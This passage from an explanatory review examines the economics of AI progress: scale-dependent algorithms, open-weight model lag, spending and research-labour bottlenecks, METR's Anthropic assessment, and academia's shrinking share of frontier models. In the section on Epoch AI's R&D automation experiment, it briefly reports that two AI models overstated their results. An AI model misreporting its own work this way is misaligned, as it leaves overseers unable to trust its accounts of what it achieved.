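The numbers depend on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. At 20 tokens per parameter, training the largest transformer in the experiments would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 reconstruction assumes about 100,000 times as much. Over that range, the estimated difference in exponents makes the transformer's advantage grow more than fiftyfold. If the true difference were a quarter smaller, the advantage would grow only about twentyfold. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes of this size and found that the two scale-dependent improvements still made up most of the gain on a log scale.

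The study's LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments support the claim that the transformer helps more at larger scale, but the factor of 352 is only a rough estimate. The study stops in 2023 and doesn't cover reinforcement learning or reasoning.

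### How the measurement changes the result

If the gain from an invention grows with compute, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. If developers trained ever larger mixture-of-experts models without inventing anything new, the models' algorithmic efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but would show no progress relative to ordinary transformers because the gain over them stays at a constant factor of two.

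Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how much this matters for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. These forecasts often use the ratio r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If past growth in compute inflated the measured efficiency gains, r is too high for these forecasts, because compute would hardly grow during the forecast period.

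Davidson uses hypothetical numbers to show that the size of the error depends on the interval between measurements. Suppose an invention improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at the scale where researchers discover it, and by a factor of 4 after training runs have grown a thousandfold. Crediting the whole factor of 4 to the invention greatly overstates what it would have achieved without the extra compute.

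A company that compares successive models makes a much smaller error. Suppose it trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, the measured efficiency gain is a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of extra compute, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is a factor of 2.5. This correction lowers the logarithmic growth rate by about a quarter, compared with more than 90% in the thousandfold example.

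Davidson guesses that companies compare models every few months, and concludes that scale-dependence probably has little effect on r. The companies have not published the data needed to check this. Even if Davidson is right, the conclusion applies only to the pace of progress at the frontier. A frontier training run can be far more than a thousand times larger than a university's, so scale-dependence could still matter a great deal for who benefits.

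### The case for small budgets

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that "meek" models, those trained or run on a small budget, will nevertheless catch up, because diminishing returns eventually make the leaders' extra spending nearly worthless.

In their main example, a leading developer and a meek one both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Each year, hardware provides 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Both developers receive these gains, but only the leader increases its spending, by 3.57 times a year. Their losses follow a version of the Chinchilla formula:

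$$L(C) = 1.7 + 1070\,C^{-0.155}$$

Working this through gives the following results.

| Years | Leader's budget | Meek model's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

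The difference peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader keeps spending more. Both models are approaching the same floor, and the leader gets close to it first, so it has little left to gain. With the smaller exponent from Kaplan's early work, the difference peaks after nine or ten years.

Whether this amounts to catching up depends on how loss relates to ability. The difference in loss shrinks, but the ratio of the meek model's reducible loss to the leader's grows from 1.8 after three years to about seven after ten. If the chance of error at each step of a long task were proportional to reducible loss, the leader's model could by then complete tasks about seven times as long.

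Gundlach and colleagues offer several reasons to focus on the difference. They convert loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and find that the gap in scores also widens and then closes. But their fitted curve levels off at 80%, so the scores have to converge once both models are near the top. When a task requires several right answers in a row, the leader keeps its advantage for longer. They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts better. By their formula, this is about 13 tokens when the gap is widest and about 80, still only a short paragraph, after 15 years.

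Another weak point is the assumption that everyone gains equally from better algorithms. Suppose the meek developer's algorithms improve only 20-fold a decade, the figure *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives for very small runs. This is pessimistic, since $1,000 buys much more compute than the 10¹⁶ FLOP of those runs. The gap in loss then peaks at 0.41 after about 4.6 years, twice as high as before, and is still 0.30 after ten years. The meek model would continue to catch up, but far more slowly.

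*Meek Models* also acknowledges that its argument is about predicting a fixed body of human text. Developers who use reinforcement learning or synthetic data can teach their models skills beyond that text, which might lead to new gains from scaling. In competitive settings such as games or cyberattacks, a slightly better model may win most of the time.

The case is stronger for running models than for training them. Gundlach and colleagues also consider a user who pays a fixed price per token. As inference gets cheaper, that price covers larger models, until the user can afford the best one available. However, someone still has to train that model. *Meek Models* mentions distilling a large model into a small one as one way to make it cheap enough for the user.

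The early data fit this distinction. The best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly closed most of the gap to the best models overall on MMLU-Pro. Gundlach and colleagues had no training compute figures, so they compared open-weight models by parameter count instead. The gap in that comparison seemed constant or growing, though they call the result inconclusive.

### How far behind open-weight models are

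In a more recent test, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scored models on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it identified the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Score on 3 December 2026 | Closed model that reached this level first | Lag on 3 December | Lag when the weights came out |
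| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (United States) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days | 175 days |

The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind, and the best American one about six. These lags grow each day until someone releases a better open model. The true lags may be longer, because closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

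Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an average lag of about four months on Epoch AI's index and calculates 4.4 months from METR's task-length data. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is longer than Raschka's figure for Kimi. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to tracking the gap over several years with a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was designed.

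Raschka's figures show that the lag has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Even a constant lag can mean a growing gap in ability, because three months of progress amounted to about 2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index before April 2024 and about 4 points afterwards.

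The short lag is good evidence that capabilities spread quickly, but weak evidence on whether developers with small training budgets can catch up. Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world, and the Chinese developers also spend far more than $1,000. A person with little money gains the ability to use a model that a large company has trained. Models that run on ordinary hardware are a closer test, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

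Both open and closed models can be cheap. *The Price of Progress* reports that in November 2025, open models offered most of the best value on GPQA at low and medium cost, while closed models had the highest scores. But Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that frontier developers are also cutting the cost of any given level of performance. OpenAI, for instance, developed GPT-5.6 Luna, the very cheap model in Epoch AI's example.

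The lag also doesn't show how much open developers depend on copying. A company can catch up by using published methods, making its own discoveries, buying more chips or training on a stronger model's answers, and all of these would produce the same scores. Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax extracted millions of exchanges from Claude suggests that some copying happens on a large scale, but it doesn't show how much the copying improved MiniMax's models.

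Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1. If Kimi's pretraining took three or four months, as outsiders estimate for the largest runs, it must have started before Fable 5.1 was available. Copying from Fable 5.1 could then have helped only with later training, though answers from older frontier models could have helped throughout.

If open models catch up mostly by copying frontier models, they will stay cheap to develop only while someone else pays to develop frontier models, and their progress will slow if the leaders stop releasing better ones. If open developers rely mainly on their own work, they could continue without the leaders and perhaps overtake them. If frontier developers manage to block the bulk collection of their models' answers and open models then fall further behind, that would suggest copying had been important.

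## Economic models of the cost of progress

Economists and AI researchers often combine diminishing returns, rising efficiency and growing budgets into a single argument for why fewer and fewer organisations can afford frontier research. It has four premises:

1. Equal steps in performance take a constant multiple of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
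2. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware supply part of each multiple.
3. Extra spending must supply the rest.
4. A developer who can't match that growth in spending falls behind.

### The spending formula

Effective compute is the product of dollars spent, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. If each g is the factor by which a quantity grows in a year, then:

$$g_{\text{spending}} = \frac{g_{\text{effective compute}}}{g_{\text{algorithms}} \times g_{\text{hardware}}}$$

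*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects estimates of most of these rates. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and pretraining algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. With hardware price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year, spending has to grow by 13.5 / (3 × 1.4), or about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run rises from $100 million to $320 million after one year and about $11 billion after four. The cost of single runs grew more slowly, by 2.4-fold a year up to 2023, possibly because developers gained more from each chip than the hardware figure reflects.

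Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, with some as high as tenfold a year. The choice of estimate doesn't affect the result as long as the goal is to keep up the past pace and algorithms keep improving at the same rate. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, effective compute grew 45-fold, and 45 / (10 × 1.4) is still 3.2. The result would change if algorithms improved faster or slower in future than they did before. The table assumes a past rate of threefold a year.

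| Future yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in spending needed to keep the old pace |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 6.4 times |
| 3 times | 3.2 times |
| 9 times (twice as fast on a log scale) | 1.07 times |

Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would therefore almost remove the need for growing budgets, unless the developer wanted to go faster than before.

### Weak points in the premises

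The assumption that equal steps in capability take equal multiples of compute holds fairly well on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues find that each tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a gain of about 15 points, so one more point takes about 17% more compute. Compute growth of 13.5 times a year should then add 17 points a year. The measured rate has been close to that since April 2024, at 15.5 points a year, but it was only 8.3 before then. On a different scale, Mertens and colleagues also find a flatter slope among larger models. If the slope halves at the frontier, a step that used to take ten times the compute would take a hundred times.

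The formula also treats algorithms and spending as independent, but some methods help only in large runs, as the work on scale-dependent improvements suggested. Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality A and T. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000, and raising A to 1,000 adds nothing until T rises too. In this model, a developer that froze its compute would soon stop benefiting from better algorithms.

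They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were scaling up and had no reason to look for others. If compute were frozen, they might look for other methods and find them. OpenAI's history is only a rough test of this. Its base models' loss barely fell during the years when it failed to scale up pretraining, but the research it accumulated then seems to have led to improvements in 2026.

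Spending has to grow only if the pace is to stay the same. With a flat budget and unchanged efficiency gains, effective compute would still grow 4.2-fold a year, which is about 55% of the old pace on a log scale. Lu works out a flat budget in terms of loss. If efficiency doubles d times a year and the scaling exponent is κ, the reducible loss after t years, as a share of its starting value, is:

$$X(t) = \left(1 + \frac{2^{dt}-1}{d\ln 2}\right)^{-\kappa}$$

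With Lu's exponent of 0.063, a flat budget lowers the reducible loss over ten years by 14% if efficiency never improves, by 25% if it doubles every two years, and by 31% if it doubles every 16 months. Even these small gains are overstated, because Lu adds up every year's compute as if it all went into one model.

A developer with a flat budget would fall behind a leader whose spending grew 3.2-fold by about 7.6 index points a year, if both used equally good methods. The best open-weight models have still stayed within months of the frontier, but their developers also raised their spending. The fourth premise is therefore sound for a developer who wants to lead, but much weaker for one who only wants to match the best model from a few months earlier.

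### When ideas get harder to find

Improving algorithms also costs money. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared the growth of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took a growing number of researchers. By the time of the study, a doubling required more than 18 times as many as in the early 1970s.

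Economists describe this with an idea production function, which relates research effort R to the growth of a technology A:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the proportional growth rate, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the technology improves. For growth to stay steady, R to the power λ has to rise as fast as A to the power β. The ratio λ/β then equals the proportional growth rate of the technology divided by that of research effort.

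Cunningham and colleagues put this ratio at about 1 for AI, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. If λ and β are both 1 and research effort stops growing, efficiency rises by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. After ten years it would be 12 times its starting level, compared with about 59,000 times if it had kept tripling.

Research spending has to grow along with training spending. Staff numbers at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year in the mid-2020s, which can't go on for long. A company that started with 1,000 researchers and tripled that number every year would have 243,000 after five years.

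*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* counts researchers, but machine learning research also requires compute. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), which Tamay Besiroglu co-wrote, therefore includes both scientists and compute in an idea production function for AI. Using data from two computer vision tasks, Besiroglu's team found that AI research depends more heavily on capital than traditional research does. Their main model assumes that compute can partly replace scientists. They tested this assumption because the model implies that the stock of compute will grow faster than the number of scientists. By 2026 the more pressing question was whether plentiful AI labour could replace compute.

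### Can research labour replace experiments?

How much research effort grows when only one input grows depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is zero, a project needs its inputs in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. Above 1, more of one input can make up for any shortage of the other. Below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits total research effort. The table shows how much total research effort grows when labour grows and experimental compute stays fixed, assuming for simplicity that the two inputs start with equal weight.

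| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, these companies used more of it per employee, and the strength of that response gives σ. The estimate was 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily.

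But a fixed amount of compute allows fewer meaningful tests as frontier models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of near-frontier size instead of computing operations, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

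Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu often had to guess wages and chip types. They also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, which fixes the number of frontier-size experiments a company could run. They warn that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong. Later accounts from Epoch AI suggest that OpenAI spent far more on experiments than on final training runs in 2024. The higher estimate fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, and a value below 1 would reverse the conclusion.

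Whitfill and Wu suggest that researchers could get around the compute shortage by learning more from small experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the frontier's compute reliably predicts results at full scale, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to predict from small tests as fixed in their data, but AI systems might improve it.

### What AI researchers can do so far

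Some direct evidence came in November, when OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks (measured by how long a person would take) that researchers gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

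The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. AI labour is therefore a large research expense, even if OpenAI's own cost is lower than the list price. It also uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026.

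Such labour will be plentiful. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 million to 170 million frontier agents at once. It is harder to know whether these agents will use experiments well.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the result carries over to frontier research, better judgement can replace some compute, which contradicts an elasticity of zero. It may not carry over, because a developer choosing a method for its largest run can't be sure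 that small tests will predict the outcome.

Inventing a new method has proved harder for AI agents. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes an experiment that gave models thousands of dollars of compute to find a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method. Agents therefore seem much better at carrying out an existing line of research than at starting a new one.

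If AI speeds up only some parts of the work, the slower parts increasingly limit overall progress. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training. Making one of them ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and even unlimited improvement to that process would at most double training's original efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts that fade unless AI can also improve the harder part.

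### METR's findings at Anthropic

The best evidence on whole companies comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check the reasoning in detail because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

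Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. If growth in training compute supplies about half of normal progress and doesn't speed up, algorithms have to improve about three times as fast, though Cotra allows for a range of two to three. If labour and experiments matter equally and experimental compute doesn't speed up either, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour required keeps rising, and Cotra's rough guess for October 2026 is tenfold. Anthropic staff informally reported a twelvefold productivity boost, which is close to that guess, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

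Returns diminish steeply when ten times as much labour only doubles progress. The increase is affordable only because AI labour costs far less than hiring nine more researchers for each one already on staff.

Tadepalli objects that growth in experimental compute probably did speed up. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but a company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more compute for tests. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. The calculation assumes that software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling progress then takes 3.5 times the labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice the labour if compute also doubles. The objection seems serious because Anthropic's total spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year,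 though nobody outside the company knows how much of the increase went on experiments.

Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling counts against the most extreme view, on which extra research labour hardly helps unless compute growth also accelerates. It doesn't test the more moderate view that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. Six days earlier, Davidson had written that the finding "rules out" strong bottleneck views. The softer wording is more accurate, especially if Tadepalli is right about experiments. Davidson also notes that METR's findings don't show how far better algorithms depend on ever larger training runs.

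Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress could accelerate without any growth in outside inputs, in which case budgets would no longer need to rise. They estimate that this requires each extra point on the Epoch index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They calculate an increase of about 9% per point from a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold boost, spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This is probably too high, since the boost is self-reported and applies to people's own work rather than to research as a whole. But the return seems to be rising as models improve. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration very loose and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

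### What a better model is worth

Rising costs need not stop investment if the results are worth even more. In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it. This implies diminishing returns, because each equal step in intelligence multiplies the resources required by a constant factor. But Altman also claimed that the value of each step grows faster than exponentially. If so, the value eventually exceeds the cost, however large that factor is, and a rational investor keeps paying.

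Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* is more sceptical. The paradox is that AI has improved remarkably quickly even though the scaling laws that inspired the spending show very poor returns. Altman's claim requires small falls in loss to bring large gains in usefulness. They may do so, but a scaling law can't show it.

Revenue growth is a partial test of whether AI companies can sustain their rising spending. If spending has to grow 3.2-fold a year, revenue has to grow at least that fast for the companies to avoid relying ever more on investors. Revenue has kept up so far. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026.

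The acceleration is less impressive than it looks because it comes largely from Anthropic's growing share of total revenue. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion, and one grows 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd considers it an open question whether Anthropic can keep growing at its earlier rate once it earns most of the revenue.

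Revenue is also an imperfect measure of value. It rises when more people adopt an existing model, even if no better one comes out, and competition can push prices far below what a model is worth to its users. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that consumers' benefit from chatbots substantially exceeds the companies' revenue. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, and the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. A gain of that size across whole economies would be valuable, but it is much smaller than the growth in spending.

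A developer's return also depends on how long its lead lasts. If a better model earns an extra $200 million a month and rivals match it after three months, the lead brings in $600 million. A one-year lead would bring in $2.4 billion. As new models become more expensive to develop, a three-month lead covers a smaller share of the cost.

Even so, a lead of a few months seems to bring in more revenue. Stewart reports that six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, although the best Chinese models are only months behind. Some of the difference must come from other causes, such as access to customers and the decision to give models away.

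### Money, power and chips

If compute spending kept growing at its current rate, the size of the economy would soon limit it, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as running out of GDP. If OpenAI's expected compute spending of $50 billion in 2026 tripled every year, it would reach $4 trillion in 2030 and exceed the current annual output of the United States, roughly $30 trillion, in 2032. Investors would presumably stop well before that unless AI had made the economy much larger.

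Physical limits could come first. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined power, chip production, data and the delays in moving data between chips. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips the tightest constraints. That is almost 10,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, so the forecast allowed rapid growth for most of the decade. Local opposition has since also become a constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that this opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

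The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a developer's training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, its share of that stock therefore grows by 36% a year. A developer that started with 5% would need the entire stock within ten years, so its growth must eventually slow towards that of the total supply.

How much this would slow progress depends on whether algorithms keep improving when compute growth slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that they don't, because algorithmic progress comes from investment in compute. In its model, the length of task that AI agents can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's compute projections at the time, agents would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than they would if the trend continued.

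The table applies both assumptions to the rates above. It shows the growth rate of effective compute, on a log scale, as a share of the rate when training compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Pace if algorithms keep improving threefold a year | Pace if algorithms slow in proportion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 times | 100% | 100% |
| 3.3 times (growth of the world's AI computing power) | 88% | 79% |
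| 2.5 times | 77% | 61% |
| 1.4 times (flat spending, better hardware) | 55% | 22% |
| No growth | 42% | 0% |

A shortage of chips would slow progress only moderately under either assumption. A halt in spending growth would slow it much more, especially if algorithms depend on compute. AI research agents could offset some of the loss. In August 2025, before the speed-up at Anthropic, experts METR surveyed gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and expert forecasters gave 8%.

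## Who can still take part in state-of-the-art research

The leading developers' spending on compute grows several-fold a year, and no university can keep up. Universities have almost stopped producing leading models, but they still publish most AI research. How much the rising costs limit researchers depends on whether they want to build a frontier model, study one, or work on problems that need only a few chips.

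### Papers, models and people

Deep learning took off suddenly after AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) used this unexpected rise to estimate how deep learning changed which groups published AI research. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, and the other 47 covered fields that deep learning had barely affected, such as mobile computing. They used a weighted combination of those 47 to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without the breakthrough.

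| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
| --- | --- |
| 46 large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | no clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

A paper counts once for every group that has an author on it, so the gains and losses needn't cancel out. Companies of all sizes gained mostly by working with universities. They published about 41 more joint papers per conference each year but only 8 more on their own. Their main partners were the top 50 universities.

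The estimates for universities outside the top 50 depend on the method of counting. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors, universities ranked 51–200 lost ground too. The evidence linking the publication trend to compute is weaker than the evidence for the trend itself. Ahmed and Wahed measured compute by the amount that each year's best-known models used, which is the same number for every company and university, so anything else that grew after 2012, such as salaries, would fit the data about as well. Abstracts from one conference support the link more directly. Lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods that need less compute, while companies and elite universities wrote more about GPUs.

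Ahmed and Wahed continued this work with Neil Thompson in a 2023 paper in *Science*, which MIT Sloan summarises. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. The share of leading AI conference papers with at least one industry author grew more slowly, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

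*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found a similar reversal among 650 notable models. Academic labs' share of the most compute-intensive quarter of models fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies working alone made 16 and universities working alone made one.

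Companies' share is even larger in newer counts. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, and a university working alone made one. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, and the count excludes universities that contribute a new method or dataset instead of a model.

Academia produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, and industry produced 11.5%. Among each year's 100 most-cited papers, the number from industry, excluding those written jointly with universities, fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. The 2024 figure may change because citations take time to accumulate, but companies seem to be publishing less of the leading research while building more of the leading models.

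The movement of PhDs into industry has also stopped growing. According to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, 63% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2024 and 32% to academia. Stanford HAI writes that industry's share has "stayed flat" since 2022, but Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026) gives a peak of 77% in 2022. These accounts are consistent if the number of new PhDs entering industry, rather than their share, stayed flat. The total number of new PhDs rose by 22%, so for every 100 graduates in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and 63% of 122 is about 77, the same number that entered industry in 2022.

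### What academics have to work with

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower, and 41% couldn't spread a job across several machines. These percentages are rough because the sample is small and mostly PhD students who saw the survey on social media or academic chat channels.

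Some respondents waited two or three days for chips, and longer before conference deadlines. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) tracked one GPU cluster for ten days and found similar delays. The median wait was almost two hours for a single GPU and two days for several. Yet on average the cluster used only 29% of its GPU computing capacity. Better scheduling and software could therefore relieve part of the shortage without new chips.

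Academics mostly give up pretraining. Between 70% and 80% of the respondents used GPUs for tasks such as adapting existing models, running them or training small ones. Only 17% pretrained language or vision models, and those had fewer than a billion parameters. Most said they would run more compute-intensive experiments if they had the hardware.

Khandelwal and colleagues then tested how much pretraining such hardware allows. For each model, they tried many combinations of memory-saving and speed-up techniques, timed a few training steps, and extrapolated to a full run. The table gives their best results for the Pythia language models on four A100 chips, in a machine that costs about $85,000.

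| Parameters | Days to pretrain |
| --- | --- |
| 410 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 18 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 |

Pythia's developers trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in three days. Four A100s could train it in 18 days with well-configured software, compared with 41 days at default settings. Configuring the software well therefore saved more time than doubling the number of chips would have. An academic group can pretrain a useful research model this way, but not a frontier one, because four A100s running at the same speed would take more than 500 years to match GPT-4's estimated training compute.

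A larger study suggests that most published research doesn't need more than this. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, were the subject of 2% of accepted papers in 2022 and 35% in 2024. Academics led 4,851 of these papers and industry researchers led 1,425.

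The median paper used four GPUs, and that number hardly changed over the three years. The mean was 46 because a few projects used enormous clusters. Such outliers help explain why, in an earlier sample of 2,333 papers, Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams with industry authors had hardware five times as powerful on average as academic teams had. Many company teams use about as many chips as academics do, but about 30% of company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team.

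Hao and colleagues found that only pretraining papers, 13% of the total, used significantly more GPUs than the others. At the one conference that publishes its rejections, rejected papers used somewhat less compute on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar. Citations rose only modestly with the number of GPUs and more clearly with their total speed.

These results probably understate the effect of scarce compute. Only about one paper in six reports how many GPUs it used. Among authors whose own accounts Hao and colleagues could compare with their papers, 46% had used more GPUs than they reported, often for experiments left out of the paper. The study also omits ideas that researchers abandoned for lack of chips, because these never led to a submitted paper.

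### Is cost the cause?

Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics are being priced out. Cost alone is enough to explain their absence from frontier model development. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that an American computing department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million on research in the latest survey year. The middle estimate for the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run, about $390 million, would use up that department's research budget for more than eight years.

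Evidence from China also suggests that organisations outside industry can build large models when a government pays for the chips. Besiroglu and colleagues note that Chinese research organisations produced a notable fraction of the large models made outside industry, and that government-sponsored labs there receive unusually generous funding and compute. But these labs can also hire engineers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

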